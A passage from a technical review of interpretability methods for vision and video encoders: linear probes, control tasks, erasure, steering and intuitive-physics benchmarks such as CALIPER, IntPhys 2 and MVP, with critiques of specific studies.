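where zᵢ is the representation of image i and yᵢ is the storm's pressure. Without the penalty λ‖w‖², a probe with 4,096 weights could fit 1,000 storms perfectly and still predict new ones badly. The penalty acts unevenly. Along a principal direction of the training data with total squared spread s, ridge regression keeps a share s/(s + λ) of the weight that an unpenalised fit would give. With λ = 100, it keeps 91% where s is 1,000 but only 9% where s is 10. If the detail of the eye lies along a weak direction, a strong penalty can make it look absent.

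The researcher chooses λ using only the training storms, fitting the probe on some of them with several values of λ and scoring each value on the rest. Picking the value that does best on the test storms would inflate the result. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) searches 20 combinations of penalty and learning rate.

The score is usually R² on held-out storms, which is 1 minus the ratio of the probe's squared error to the squared error of always predicting the mean. The normalised error, which is the root-mean-square error divided by the standard deviation over the same storms, is √(1 − R²). An R² of 0.99 therefore means a typical error of 10% of the standard deviation, and an R² of 0.70 means 55%.

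### What a more flexible probe adds

Suppose a representation contains the force on an object and its acceleration, but not its mass. A small neural network used as a probe could learn to divide force by acceleration and predict the mass well, even though the encoder never computed it. A linear probe can't divide, which is the main reason to prefer it. This safeguard is only partial, because if the representation contains the logarithms of force and acceleration, a linear probe can find the logarithm of the mass by subtraction.

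Flexible probes are still useful, because an encoder may store a quantity in a form that no weighted sum can recover. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) uses the same attentive probe on every encoder. The probe learns how much weight to give each patch and has about 15.9 million parameters. Differences in probe size therefore can't explain how the encoders rank, but part of each score may still come from what the probe learned rather than from what the encoder stored. A larger probe can also do worse. In *From Edges to Depth* (2026), a linear probe with 769 parameters estimated depth better than a network with 197,000, which overfitted.

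### Control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured how much a probe can learn without help from the encoder. Hewitt and Liang trained probes on representations from ELMo, a language model, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random label and used the same label wherever the word occurred. ELMo could not have learned these labels, so a probe could succeed only by memorising the label for each word. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

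A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised the selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. The larger probe often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name, when the correct label was singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the probe itself combined separate signs of a plural and of a name.

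They also probed an untrained network that received ELMo's basic word vectors. The probe's accuracy was 96.3%, compared with 96.6% on ELMo's second layer, so by accuracy alone the training seemed to have added almost nothing. Selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for ELMo's second layer, which suggests that the probe on the untrained network relied more on recognising individual words.

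*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that such a control task may be trivial, since the best model for it only memorises. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) adds that it's unclear how to extend control tasks from single words to whole sentences.

Hewitt and Liang's control is also hard to apply to images, because it relies on the same words occurring in the training and test sets, and images rarely repeat. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, describes the control as random labels assigned to inputs, and vision researchers tend to use it in that form. *Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers* (2025) reports that after the training labels of 1,000 image classes were shuffled, test accuracy stayed between 0.02% and 0.20%, where chance is 0.1%. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) also reports poor scores with shuffled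 labels, on the visual features of the model LLaVA-NeXT.

These results make a leak between training and test images unlikely, but they give little evidence about memorisation, because a probe that had memorised every training image would still score at chance on new ones. A closer equivalent of the original control would assign each storm a random pressure and put different images of that storm in the training and test sets. A high score would then show that the probe can easily recognise individual storms.

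### Untrained networks and raw pixels

For images, an encoder with random weights is a more informative control. *From Edges to Depth* reports a mean depth error of 0.875 m for the best linear probe on a pretrained transformer, compared with about 1.07 m for the same network with random weights. (The paper calls this a 23% reduction, but the two figures imply 18%.) The gap is probably small because a transformer receives the position of each patch along with its content, and the bottom of an indoor photograph usually shows what is nearest the camera. The probe can therefore use height in the picture as a cue for depth even if the encoder has learned nothing.

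*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) gives a more general reason, which is that a weighted sum of enough random features can approximate almost any smooth function of the input. In the paper's simulation with two underlying quantities, a linear probe on an untrained network about 100 units wide reached an R² close to 1.

They therefore suggest also running the probe in reverse, to see how much of the variation in the representation the quantities explain. At a width of 1,024, the two quantities explained about 20% of it in the untrained network, 78% in a trained network, and 99% in one trained with a penalty on large weights, although a probe could read them almost perfectly from all three. Six pretrained vision transformers, including DINOv3 models, showed more of this structure than a random network would but far less than the ideal.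 A low reverse score isn't necessarily a fault, because a satellite image contains much besides pressure, and a general-purpose encoder has to represent the rest too.

Belinkov recommends comparing every probe score with a lower and an upper bound. The lower bound can come from an untrained network, and the upper bound from a model trained directly to predict the quantity. For physical quantities, raw pixels are another useful baseline. If ridge regression on the pixels does as well as the probe, the encoder has not made the quantity easier to read out.

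A related method, conditional probing, measures what a representation adds to information the researcher already has. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026) applies it by comparing a readout from a baseline alone with a readout from the baseline and the representation together. For storms, the baseline could be latitude and season, which predict some of the variation in pressure without any image.

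### Erasing a quantity

None of these controls shows whether a model uses what the probe reads. Belinkov describes experiments in which probes could recover a property even though it was no help in the task the model had learned. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use by erasing properties from BERT, a language model that predicts words. They fitted a linear probe for a property, removed the directions it used, and fitted a new probe to what remained. For a single direction of unit length u, the removal turns the representation h into

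h′ = h − (h · u)u.

"Amnesic Probing" trained a linear probe to predict a linguistic property from BERT's representations, then removed the directions the probe used. It repeated this until a new probe did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. It then passed the altered representations to BERT's word-prediction layer and measured how much its accuracy fell.

Removing many directions can damage any model, so they also removed an equal number of random directions. In a further control, they gave the network the erased labels back and retrained its last layer. If that restored the accuracy, the erasure had probably removed little else that mattered. The table shows results from a test in which BERT could see the word it had to predict, where its accuracy before erasure was 94%.

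| Erased property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

Erasing part-of-speech information hurt BERT's word prediction far more than removing random directions did, so the prediction evidently depended on that information. A probe could find the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% from guessing, but erasing that information did no harm. Erasing grammatical relations required removing nearly all of BERT's 768 directions, and random removal would have caused most of the same damage. When the word was hidden, as in BERT's training, accuracy was the same after erasing grammatical relations as after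 random removal.

Many researchers shorten this procedure by removing only the first probe's direction. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, explains why this fails. Suppose a representation stores a quantity twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Erasing that copy leaves the quantity fully readable from the second. The model may fail or keep working, depending on which copy it uses, and neither outcome shows whether it needs the quantity.

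Jiang tested small sequence models on tasks such as tracking whether the number of 1s so far is odd. After he removed one direction, a refitted probe came within 0.02 of its original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs. On two of the three tasks, the models lost at most 4.9% of their accuracy when one direction was removed. When he removed up to 100 directions, they lost 78% to 98% of their above-chance accuracy in nine of ten cases, compared with at most 4% for random directions. Many of these erasures were still incomplete at 100 directions. Jiang recommends refitting a probe after every erasure, which takes little work and shows whether the quantity is gone.

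The iterative method can also remove too much. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compares it with mean projection and LEACE, which are newer and more precise. In two of three cases, random removal hurt the model more than iterative erasure did, so those results were not evidence that the model used the erased information. This did not happen with either of the newer methods.

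Erasure also works inside vision transformers. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (2026) describes zeroing about 20 features that encode a patch's position in the image. A probe's accuracy for position then dropped and recovered by no more than 1.5 points in any later layer. Zeroing the same number of random features had no such effect. The later layers therefore had no spare copy of the position to restore it from, at least not in a form that a linear probe could read.

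### CALIPER: two strikes and a prediction

*CALIPER* (Mehta and Baviskar, 2026) applies several of these controls to a physical prediction. In a simulator, a puck strikes a box, which slides until friction stops it. The box's mass (0.15 to 0.75 kg) and friction coefficient (0.12 to 0.32) are unknown and cannot be inferred from its colour or size. The encoder receives two complete "calibration" clips, which show strikes at 0.45 and 0.75 m/s. A third clip shows a strike at a speed between 0.40 and 0.85 m/s and ends at the moment of contact. The task is to predict how far the box then slides.

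Textbook mechanics shows how much inference this requires. If the puck has mass M and speed v, and the box has mass m and friction coefficient μ, the sliding distance d follows

log d = 2 log v − 2 log(1 + m/M) − log μ + constant,

provided that all the boxes are equally bouncy. The two terms in m and μ are the same at every strike, so one observed slide fixes their sum. A box that slides 5 cm at 0.45 m/s should slide about 14 cm at 0.75 m/s. The readout can therefore do well by measuring how far the box slid, without separating mass from friction. Mehta and Baviskar come to the same view of what their readout does.

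They compared eight representations on 2,000 simulated episodes. Five came from pretrained encoders: V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE (a masked autoencoder for video), the image model DINOv2, and VC-1 and R3M, two image encoders for robotics trained on first-person video. The other three were an untrained vision transformer, raw pixels, and the differences between successive frames. They used ridge regression to predict the logarithm of the distance from two inputs, each representation of the clips and the speed of the third strike. To check that the readout used the box's own history, they also replaced the box's calibration clips with another box's.

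The test used a clean scene and a varied scene. The clean scene had a fixed camera and an otherwise empty table. In the varied scene, the camera position, lighting, floor colour and two irrelevant objects changed with every clip, but the physics stayed the same.

| Representation | R², clean scene | R², varied scene | Typical miss, varied scene (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 0.995 | 0.974 | 4.0 |
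| Frame differences | 0.996 | 0.944 | 5.7 |
| VideoMAE | 0.994 | 0.912 | 7.1 |
| Raw pixels | 0.996 | 0.861 | 8.5 |
| VC-1 | 0.985 | 0.712 | 13.2 |
| R3M | 0.990 | 0.703 | 12.7 |
| DINOv2 | 0.980 | 0.673 | 13.5 |
| Untrained transformer | 0.977 | 0.476 | 19.6 |
| Strike speed only | 0.524 | 0.514 | 19.0 |

The last column comes from a separate test that used the readout to choose a strike speed for reaching a given distance, then simulated a strike at that speed.

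In the clean scene, the calibration clips raised R² by about 0.50 for every representation, and swapping them removed the gain, so the readout was using the box's own slides. Yet all eight representations scored within 0.020 of one another, so the test could not rank them. With a fixed camera, a given slide always moves the box between the same pixels, and a weighted sum of pixels can measure the slide. Mehta and Baviskar argue that any transformation that keeps different images distinct would preserve this information. That condition is slightly too weak, because such a transformation could still scramble the positions so that a linear readout could not recover them. The random-feature theory of Kutluozen and colleagues better explains the untrained network's score of 0.977.

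In the varied scene, the scores spanned a range of 0.498. The box now shifts in the image when the camera moves as well as when the box slides, and the untrained network's features don't separate these two causes. That network scored slightly lower than the strike speed alone. The representations ranked in nearly the same order with only 75 training episodes.

Mehta and Baviskar read this order as a ranking of physical inference, because swapping the clips still removes every gain. The swap shows that the readout uses the box's own slides, but not that the encoders differ in how well they infer physical properties. Once the readout has measured a slide, little physical inference is left, so the ranking may mainly reflect how well each representation measures distance when the camera moves. Frame differences rank second even though they involve no learning, which fits that interpretation.

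### Where the probes went wrong

Mehta and Baviskar also fitted probes for mass and friction in the clean scene. For the encoders that process one frame at a time, they either averaged the frames or joined them end to end. The last two columns show how much the R² of the distance prediction fell after they erased mass.

| Representation | Friction probe, frames averaged | Friction probe, frames joined | Loss from erasing mass, clean | Loss from erasing mass, varied |
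|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained transformer | 0.361 | 0.672 | 0.025 | 0.000 |
| VC-1 | 0.390 | 0.633 | 0.130 | 0.219 |
| DINOv2 | 0.291 | 0.451 | 0.190 | 0.208 |
| R3M | 0.792 | 0.792 | 0.004 | 0.208 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 0.904 | n/a | 0.219 | 0.333 |
| Frame differences | 0.963 | n/a | 0.306 | 0.373 |
| Raw pixels | 0.940 | n/a | 0.001 | 0.350 |

Joining the frames instead of averaging them raised the untrained network's friction score from 0.361 to 0.672, moving it ahead of VC-1, but didn't change its distance predictions. Friction determines how quickly the box slows down, so the box's position in each frame helps a probe predict it. Averaging discards the order of the frames. A probe can apparently predict the total distance either way. A ranking of encoders by friction score would therefore partly reflect how the frames were combined, which Mehta and Baviskar say papers rarely report.

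Erasing mass from raw pixels lowered the score by 0.001 in the clean scene and 0.350 in the varied one. Mehta and Baviskar attribute the difference to redundancy. With a fixed camera, the pixels record the box's position in every frame, so erasing one direction leaves other copies of the information. When the camera moves, those copies are no longer usable.

This explanation is plausible but conflicts with the paper's description of the method, which removed directions until a mass probe fell to chance. If that had happened, the distance prediction should have become less accurate. Heavy boxes slide less far, so a linear probe could have estimated mass from an accurate distance prediction. A loss of 0.001 therefore suggests that the erasure in the clean scene was incomplete. Refitting the mass probe, as Jiang recommends, and reporting its score would show whether it was. Until then, the two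 figures show that the result of an erasure can depend heavily on the scene, but they are weak evidence that the readout requires mass in one scene and not in the other.

### Three checks for a benchmark

Mehta and Baviskar recommend that a benchmark report, among other things, how much each change to the physics alters the outcome, measured in the simulator without any model. In their earlier benchmark, changing the property had practically no effect on the outcome in 13 of 20 combinations of task and property. Some tests, for example, varied the mass of an object in free fall, where mass doesn't affect the motion. The benchmark's code had also replaced two encoders with random networks when their weights failed to load, and the results listed one of them as a physics-aware world model.

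They also ask for the scores of random features, raw pixels and the best model side by side. If these differ by only a few hundredths, the scene determines the score and the benchmark can't rank encoders. A claim that a representation uses a property should be supported by a swap or an erasure. Given the doubt about their own erasure, any erasure should be accompanied by a refitted probe.

CALIPER is a preprint by two independent researchers, and it covers only simulated clips of rigid boxes, with one collision per clip. The varied scene needed a wider camera view, which also made the boxes look smaller, so Mehta and Baviskar can't tell which change caused the drop in scores. Some of their figures for DINOv2 are also inconsistent. The friction probe scores 0.291 in the main results and 0.345 in a robustness check, although the paper states that a new random split changes every result by at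 most 0.01. Discrepancies of that size would not erase the gap between V-JEPA 2 and the untrained network, but they are larger than the difference between VC-1 and R3M in the varied scene.

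## Studies of physical quantities inside video models

Video shows how objects move as well as where they are, so several teams have tested whether quantities such as speed and direction can be read from frozen video models, and whether the models can separate possible events from impossible ones. Published scores for the same model range from nearly perfect to worse than guessing, mostly because the tests, probes and scoring differ.

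### The models and the tests

The studies below examine V-JEPA 2, which predicts representations, or VideoMAE and its successor VideoMAE-v2, which predict pixels. Two of the studies also examine video diffusion models, which learn to generate video by removing noise step by step. Diffusion models usually work on compressed video. A separate network called an autoencoder compresses the video and turns it back into pixels.

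Most of the tests adapt a method from research on infants, who tend to look longer at events that violate their expectations. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) describes the equivalent for video models. Researchers compute a surprise score for each frame, such as the model's prediction error, and expect possible videos to score lower than impossible ones. Most of the studies below instead fitted a probe to videos labelled possible or impossible, which makes the task easier because the probe learns from examples of violations.

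The IntPhys benchmark shows simple rendered scenes in matched possible and impossible versions. In the impossible one, an object might vanish, turn from a cube into a cone or reverse its path for no reason. InfLevel adds violations of gravity and solidity. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (Esmati, Nath and colleagues, 2026) describes InfLevel's scenes as longer and more cluttered.

*IntPhys 2* (2025) introduces a harder successor to IntPhys, with moving cameras, changing shadows and natural obstructions. Its main set has 253 scenes, each with two possible and two impossible clips. Most models in the original evaluation scored about 50%, the score expected from guessing, while people scored nearly 100%.

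Minimal video pairs (MVP) is a test made of pairs of similar-looking videos that share a question but have opposite answers. A model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both videos. Because a pure video encoder can't read the text questions, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, kept the 4,943 pairs that ask whether an event is plausible and turned the answers into labels. More than half of those pairs come from InfLevel, so the two tests overlap.

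### Speed early, direction later

*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* fitted linear probes at every layer of V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2. On IntPhys, the V-JEPA 2 probes scored close to 50% in the first layers, then rose abruptly to between 85% and 95% about a third of the way through the network. The rise came at the same depth for vanishing objects, changes of shape and broken paths. Scores peaked in the middle third and declined towards the output, so probing only the last layer would underestimate what the encoder contains. The largest VideoMAE-v2 showed a similar rise, but the smaller versions did not reliably do so.

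The team rendered clips of a ball moving in a straight line over a plain floor, seen from above, to find out which quantities appear at that depth. In 392 clips the ball moved at a constant speed, which varied between clips along with its direction and starting position (seven speeds, eight directions and seven positions). In another 280 it accelerated from rest. Speed and the size of the acceleration were readable from the early layers. Direction became reliably readable only about a third of the way through the model, at the same depth where the difference between possible and impossible events became readable.

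The early layers contain signals about direction, but these are tied to particular places in the frame. A probe trained on one half of the frame did poorly on the other half. At about the ninth of V-JEPA 2 Large's 24 layers, such probes began to work on the other half too, and a single patch was enough to read the direction. The same pattern appeared in videos with several objects, although the plotted scores were much lower.

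The finding about acceleration is less secure. The researchers conclude that the encoder does not derive acceleration from velocity, because acceleration becomes readable no later than velocity. But every accelerating ball started at rest, so its average speed over a clip of length T was aT/2, where a is its acceleration. The clips last two thirds of a second, so an acceleration of 6 m/s² always goes with an average speed of 2 m/s. The acceleration probe may therefore have been reading average speed. Clips in which starting speed and acceleration vary independently would distinguish the two.

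### One physics code or several

A video game's physics engine stores an object's velocity once and uses it for every calculation. Video encoders might do something similar, or they might keep separate information for separate tasks.

In V-JEPA 2, many individual units respond most strongly to one direction of motion. The researchers fitted each unit's activity as

activity = β₀ + β₁·cos θ + β₂·sin θ,

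where θ is the direction in which the ball moves. The preferred directions of the units together cover the full circle, much as those of direction-sensitive neurons do in the visual cortex. There was no such ring for speed.

The code for direction takes up far more than the two dimensions of a circle. The team erased it in rounds, as in "Amnesic Probing", each time training a probe and removing the dimensions it used. Making direction unreadable took 40 to 50 rounds at the depth where it first becomes readable, and up to 80 near the output. These counts may be too high because, with a few hundred clips and 1,024 numbers per clip, each probe finds the relevant dimensions only approximately, and erasing them leaves a remainder for the next probe to find.

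To test for a shared code, the researchers compared the part of the representation used by the direction probes (A) with the part used by the possible-or-impossible probes (B). Let the columns of Q_A and Q_B be perpendicular unit vectors that span A and B. The share of B that lies within A is

‖Q_AᵀQ_B‖² / dim(B),

where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. In the middle layers of V-JEPA 2 Large this share was 7% to 13%. That is what chance would give, because a random subspace with 66 to 136 of the 1,024 dimensions contains 6% to 13% of any other direction on average. The average angle between the two parts was about 70°, and it falls short of 90° only because the direction subspace is so large.

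This is evidence against an encoder that uses one stored variable for both direction and possibility, but it doesn't rule out one that computes possibility from direction. A ball can move left in both possible and impossible clips, so its direction at any one moment doesn't show whether a clip is possible. A change of direction without a cause could show that the clip is impossible. An encoder could use direction to detect that change and store the result in a separate part of the representation, and the two probes would still have almost nothing in common.

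Another experiment from the same study is more informative. The team stopped the attention layers around the one-third depth from combining patches that are close together in space or time:

| Nearby patches blocked | Direction (R²) | Possible or impossible (%) | Objects in photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3 | 33.7 |
| In space | 0.93 | 62.2 | 33.5 |
| In time | 0.83 | 51.9 | 30.3 |
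| In both, over shorter distances | 0.14 | 61.7 | 33.1 |

The researchers take this as evidence that both physical tasks depend on the same local processing. The scores also show that either ability can be impaired more than the other. After attention over time was blocked, direction was still fairly readable, but the possible-or-impossible score fell to about the level of guessing. Blocking both kinds of attention made direction nearly unreadable but left that score at 61.7%. If both tasks relied on a single stored variable, the two scores should fall together. This argument assumes that the team refitted the probes after each change, because an old probe can fail even when the altered representation still contains the quantity.

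### Why the scores disagree

Punzo and colleagues compared three kinds of probe. The linear probe and a small neural network received an average over all patches and times. A temporal attentive probe received every patch separately and had attention layers of its own, so it could compare one moment with another. For V-JEPA 2, the percentages of pairs and scenes correct were:

| Readout | MVP pairs | IntPhys 2 scenes |
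|---|---|---|
| Linear | 47.9 | 38.6 |
| Small neural network | 86.3 | 54.2 |
| Temporal attentive | 94.4 | 66.0 |
| Guessing | 25.0 | 16.7 |

Across three versions of V-JEPA, the linear probe scored 43% to 48% on MVP and the attentive probe 92.5% to 95.0%.

*What, Where, and How* reports a very different result on IntPhys 2. Its linear classifiers, fitted on averaged features from V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2, had validation AUCs between 42.8% and 53.7%, where guessing gives 50%. No layer did clearly better. The same method recognised camera movements with an average AUC above 90%, so the researchers conclude that these models barely encode intuitive physics.

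Part of the explanation is that IntPhys 2 is a harder test. Esmati and colleagues used the same linear method on several test sets. The smaller V-JEPA 2 encoder averaged 71% on IntPhys and InfLevel, while every model they tested scored between about 55% and 68% on IntPhys 2. MVP also seems easier than IntPhys 2 for the attentive probe, though the two tests are scored differently.

The scoring rule used by Punzo and colleagues makes their linear results look weaker than they are. An IntPhys 2 scene counts as correct only if both possible clips score higher than both impossible ones. There are six ways to choose the top two of four clips and only one is right, so guessing scores 16.7%. The linear probe scores 38.6%, more than twice that. If the scores within a scene are roughly normal, 38.6% corresponds to ranking a possible clip above an impossible clip from the same scene about 71% of the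 time.

An AUC over all clips mostly compares clips from different scenes, which is harder than comparing clips from the same scene. Suppose a probe always scores a possible clip 1 point higher than an impossible clip from the same scene, but all the scores in each scene also shift by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10 points. The probe ranks the clips within every scene perfectly, yet its AUC over all clips is only about 53%.

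But scoring can't explain the whole gap, because Esmati and colleagues also scored clips one at a time, with linear probes on V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2, and got results above 50%. Also, the AUCs in *What, Where, and How* are the best from a search over at least 25 layers and seven classifier settings. Even if the features contained no information, the best of so many attempts should be slightly above 50%, but several of these AUCs are between 42% and 46%.

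The most likely cause of the near-chance result is how the researchers split the data. They describe a 70/30 split that balances the labels, but do not mention keeping clips from the same scene together. Each scene has four clips, two with each label, so a classifier that recognises the scene and copies the label of one of its other clips at random would be right only a third of the time. Punzo and colleagues avoided this by keeping all four clips on the same side of the split. Some training scores are also suspicious. One classifier had an AUC of 25.8% on the clips used to fit it, which suggests an error in the fitting or the scoring. The near-chance result is therefore poor evidence that the information is missing.

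The attentive probe may have scored high by learning signs of how the makers of the videos produced the violations, as LLaVA-1.5 apparently did with the edited scenes of Esfahani and colleagues. The probe learned from 2,965 MVP pairs, and the test pairs came from the same sources and question types. When Punzo and colleagues shuffled the labels within each training pair, the V-JEPA 2 score fell to 8.8%. It fell below 25% because the probe tended to give both videos of a pair the same answer. This result makes a leak unlikely, but an untrained encoder would again be a more informative control.

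They also tested whether the probes depend on motion. When one frame was repeated for the whole clip, the V-JEPA 2 score on MVP fell from 94.0% to 21.5% in the run they used for this test, so a still picture is not enough. When the frames were shuffled, it fell to 64.4%, still far above guessing. Some of that drop may have occurred because the probe had only seen normal videos. On IntPhys 2, shuffling did not change the attentive score of V-JEPA 2.1. Some violations are visible without the order of events, for example when an object is a cube in some frames and a cone in others.

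Small differences on IntPhys 2 mean little. The test split has only 51 scenes, so one scene changes the score by about two points, and V-JEPA 2's score with an attentive probe had a standard deviation of 11.8 points across three runs. The study provides evidence of a modest linear signal on IntPhys 2 and a much larger gain from complex probes on MVP, but it does not establish a ranking of the best encoders.

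### Inside video diffusion models

A diffusion model normally starts from noise and ends with a video. To examine its response to an existing video, Esmati and colleagues ran the process backwards. The model moves a compressed video Z from noise at time 0 to a clean video at time 1 according to

dZ/dt = v(Z, t),

where v is the output of the network. Starting from the clean video, they took 100 small steps in the opposite direction,

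Z(t − Δt) ≈ Z(t) − Δt · v(Z(t), t),

and recorded the activity of every block of layers along the way. They then fitted linear probes on the recordings to separate possible from impossible videos.

The study tested three models: WAN, CogVideoX and LTX-Video. Averaged over IntPhys and InfLevel, probes on WAN, which was trained only to generate video, scored 81.3%, compared with 71.4% for the smaller V-JEPA 2 encoder. Probes on the compressed video alone scored 50%, so the signal became linearly readable only inside the diffusion network.

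The comparison with V-JEPA 2 is less striking because the figures compared are averages over all layers, and V-JEPA 2's early layers contain almost no readable signal on IntPhys. If a third of its layers scored 50% and the rest 82%, the average would be 71%. Averaging favours a model whose signal is spread over more layers, even if another model's best layers are equally good. WAN's best block reached 88.9%, which is within the range that *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* reports for V-JEPA 2 on IntPhys.

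In simulated videos of a thrown ball, linear probes also recovered the ball's starting position almost perfectly from all three diffusion models. For starting velocity, R² was 0.88 for WAN and at least 0.99 for the other two. Results for V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE were about as good. These videos are clean scenes with a single ball, and even raw pixels did well on such scenes in the CALIPER experiments.

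The study's subtitle, "When Video Diffusion Models Know More Than They Show", contrasts these readings with the videos such models generate. According to earlier research that Esmati and colleagues cite, diffusion models fail to extend simple mechanics beyond their training data and instead imitate the nearest familiar example. But the probe scores come from existing test videos, while the evidence of broken rules comes from videos generated in other studies. A violation might be readable from a model's internal states when it processes an existing video but not when it generates the violation itself. Researchers could test this by asking people to mark violations in generated videos and applying the probe to the internal states that produced those videos.

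Using 20 backward steps instead of 100 reduced the probe's accuracy on WAN from 82% to 57%, although the model could still reconstruct the video with only mild loss of quality. Esmati and colleagues infer that the physical information belongs to the exact path between noise and video. A simpler explanation is that large steps add errors to the internal states, and the probe is more sensitive to them than the reconstruction is. A more accurate stepping method restored some of the probe's accuracy, as either explanation would predict.

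They also added noise to one block at a time while the model generated a video, then used the probe to judge whether the new video was less plausible. In WAN, the physical signal was most readable in block 22 of 30, but noise did the most harm in the early blocks, especially around blocks 3 to 5. Where a quantity is easiest to read is therefore a poor guide to which blocks influence the result. However, the experiment doesn't show that the physics is located in the early blocks, because noise added there passes through every later block and can spoil the whole picture. The probe may then rate the video as implausible regardless of how the objects in it behave.

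### What steering changes

In steering, the opposite of erasure, a researcher adds a vector to the representation to raise or lower a quantity, then looks for an effect. Because steering is an intervention, it could in principle show that a model uses the quantity, but what it shows in practice depends on where the researcher measures the effect.

Alam (2026), in *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, steered a small VideoMAE with 12 layers. He fitted a linear probe at layer 5 (counting from 0) to separate possible from impossible IntPhys videos and used its weights w as the steering vector. He added

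α · w/‖w‖

to every patch, where α sets the strength. At α = 5, the probability of "impossible" rose from an average of 0.595 to 1.000, and at α = −5 it fell to about zero. He concludes that the model's physical reasoning can be steered directly.

But the probability comes from the same probe that supplied the vector. The probe's output before conversion to a probability is w·f + b, where f is the average over patches. Adding the vector raises this output by exactly α‖w‖, regardless of what the video shows or what the rest of the network does. With a large enough α, any linear probe on any representation would give the same result, even if it were trained on random labels.

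Alam also reports that steering works at layers 0 to 5 but has no effect at layers 6 to 11, and takes this as a sign that the physics is located in the earlier layers. But he measured the effect at layer 5, and information in this network flows only forwards, so changes at layers 6 to 11 could not have affected the measurement. The results for layers 0 to 4 are more informative, because those changes passed through at least one further layer and still affected the measurement.

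The probe is also a problem, because Alam reversed its sign when its validation accuracy was below 50% and reported the reversed accuracy. He attributes scores below 50% to the small number of training videos. They could also occur if matched clips with opposite labels were divided between the training and validation sets, as probably happened with IntPhys 2. His split balances the labels, but he does not mention keeping matched clips together. If they were divided, reversing the sign would make scene recognition look like knowledge of physics. The probe's accuracy was nearly the same at layer 0 (69.8%) and layer 5 (70.1%), which would be odd if the network had to build up the signal through its layers.

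*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* reports a more careful experiment, which steered the ball's direction in V-JEPA 2 Large towards a single target using up to 20 probes at once. A separate probe, fitted on different videos, measured the result. Before steering, its reading was 82.9° from the target on average. Steering with all 20 probes reduced this to 11.9°, while steering with one to five left it above 50°.

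The separate probe rules out the circularity in Alam's test. It shows that the vectors changed the readable direction of motion in general, and that this information is spread over many dimensions. But this probe also read the steered layer, so the experiment doesn't show how later layers or the model's predictor use the direction.

Measuring the model's output would be better, but a change in the output would still not show that the model uses the probed quantity. Suppose that a representation has one number for an object's speed and another for its brightness, and that fast objects in the training videos tend to be bright. If the speed measurement is noisy, a probe for speed will put weight on both numbers. If the two weights are equal, and the model's output is three times the brightness and ignores speed, then adding the probe's unit vector with strength α raises the output by about 2.1α,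 entirely through brightness.

A steered representation may also be unlike any that a real video produces. *What, Where, and How* compares two paths between the representations of two moments of a clip in V-JEPA 2. A straight line strayed further from the representations of real frames, and retrieved less consistent pictures, than a curve through the representations of the moments in between. The curve had an advantage because it was drawn through real representations, but steering in a straight line still risks moving away from the representations that real videos produce. A large enough push in any direction may disrupt a model's output, so researchers need to compare the effect of steering with that of random vectors of the same length.

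If a video model uses its representation of a physical quantity, changing that representation should alter the model's predictions as a real change in the quantity would. Researchers could test this with V-JEPA 2's predictor. A ball moving right at 3 m/s will be 1 m further right after a third of a second. If researchers steer its represented direction from right to up, the predicted representation should match that of a ball 1 m above the starting point, with the same speed and colour. Steering halfway should put the ball halfway along the arc between those two positions, and random vectors should not move it in any consistent way. If the prediction changes but does not follow this pattern, the steering vector affects the output, but it remains unclear whether the model uses it as the ball's direction.

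## Formal tests of whether a representation preserves the physical system

Most probes and steering experiments deal with one quantity at a time, but a physical system also has relations among its quantities and rules for how those quantities change. Yao and colleagues therefore define what it would mean for a representation to preserve a whole system, a property they call structural isomorphism. They derive tests from this definition and apply them to storms.

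### The definition

In this framework, the state y consists of m numbers, and the representation z normally contains many more. The law ẏ = f(y) can differ between regimes, and the structural invariants are constraints P(y) = 0 that every possible state satisfies.

The representation is structurally isomorphic to the system if

z = Ay + ε(y),

where A is a matrix that stays the same in every regime and never gives two different states the same value of Ay. The residual ε is whatever Ay leaves unexplained. It may differ between regimes, but its average size has to stay below a limit ε̄ in each of them. Its variation, the average of ‖J‖, has to stay below a limit δ̄. Here J is the matrix of derivatives of ε with respect to y, so it measures how much the residual changes when the state changes slightly.

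The encoder can mix pressure and wind across thousands of coordinates, as long as the same weighted sums recover them in every regime. Yao and colleagues add that using weighted sums does not assume that the physics is linear.

### Three consequences

Because A keeps different states apart, some matrix L undoes it, so that LA is the identity. Multiplying the definition by L gives

Lz = y + Lε.

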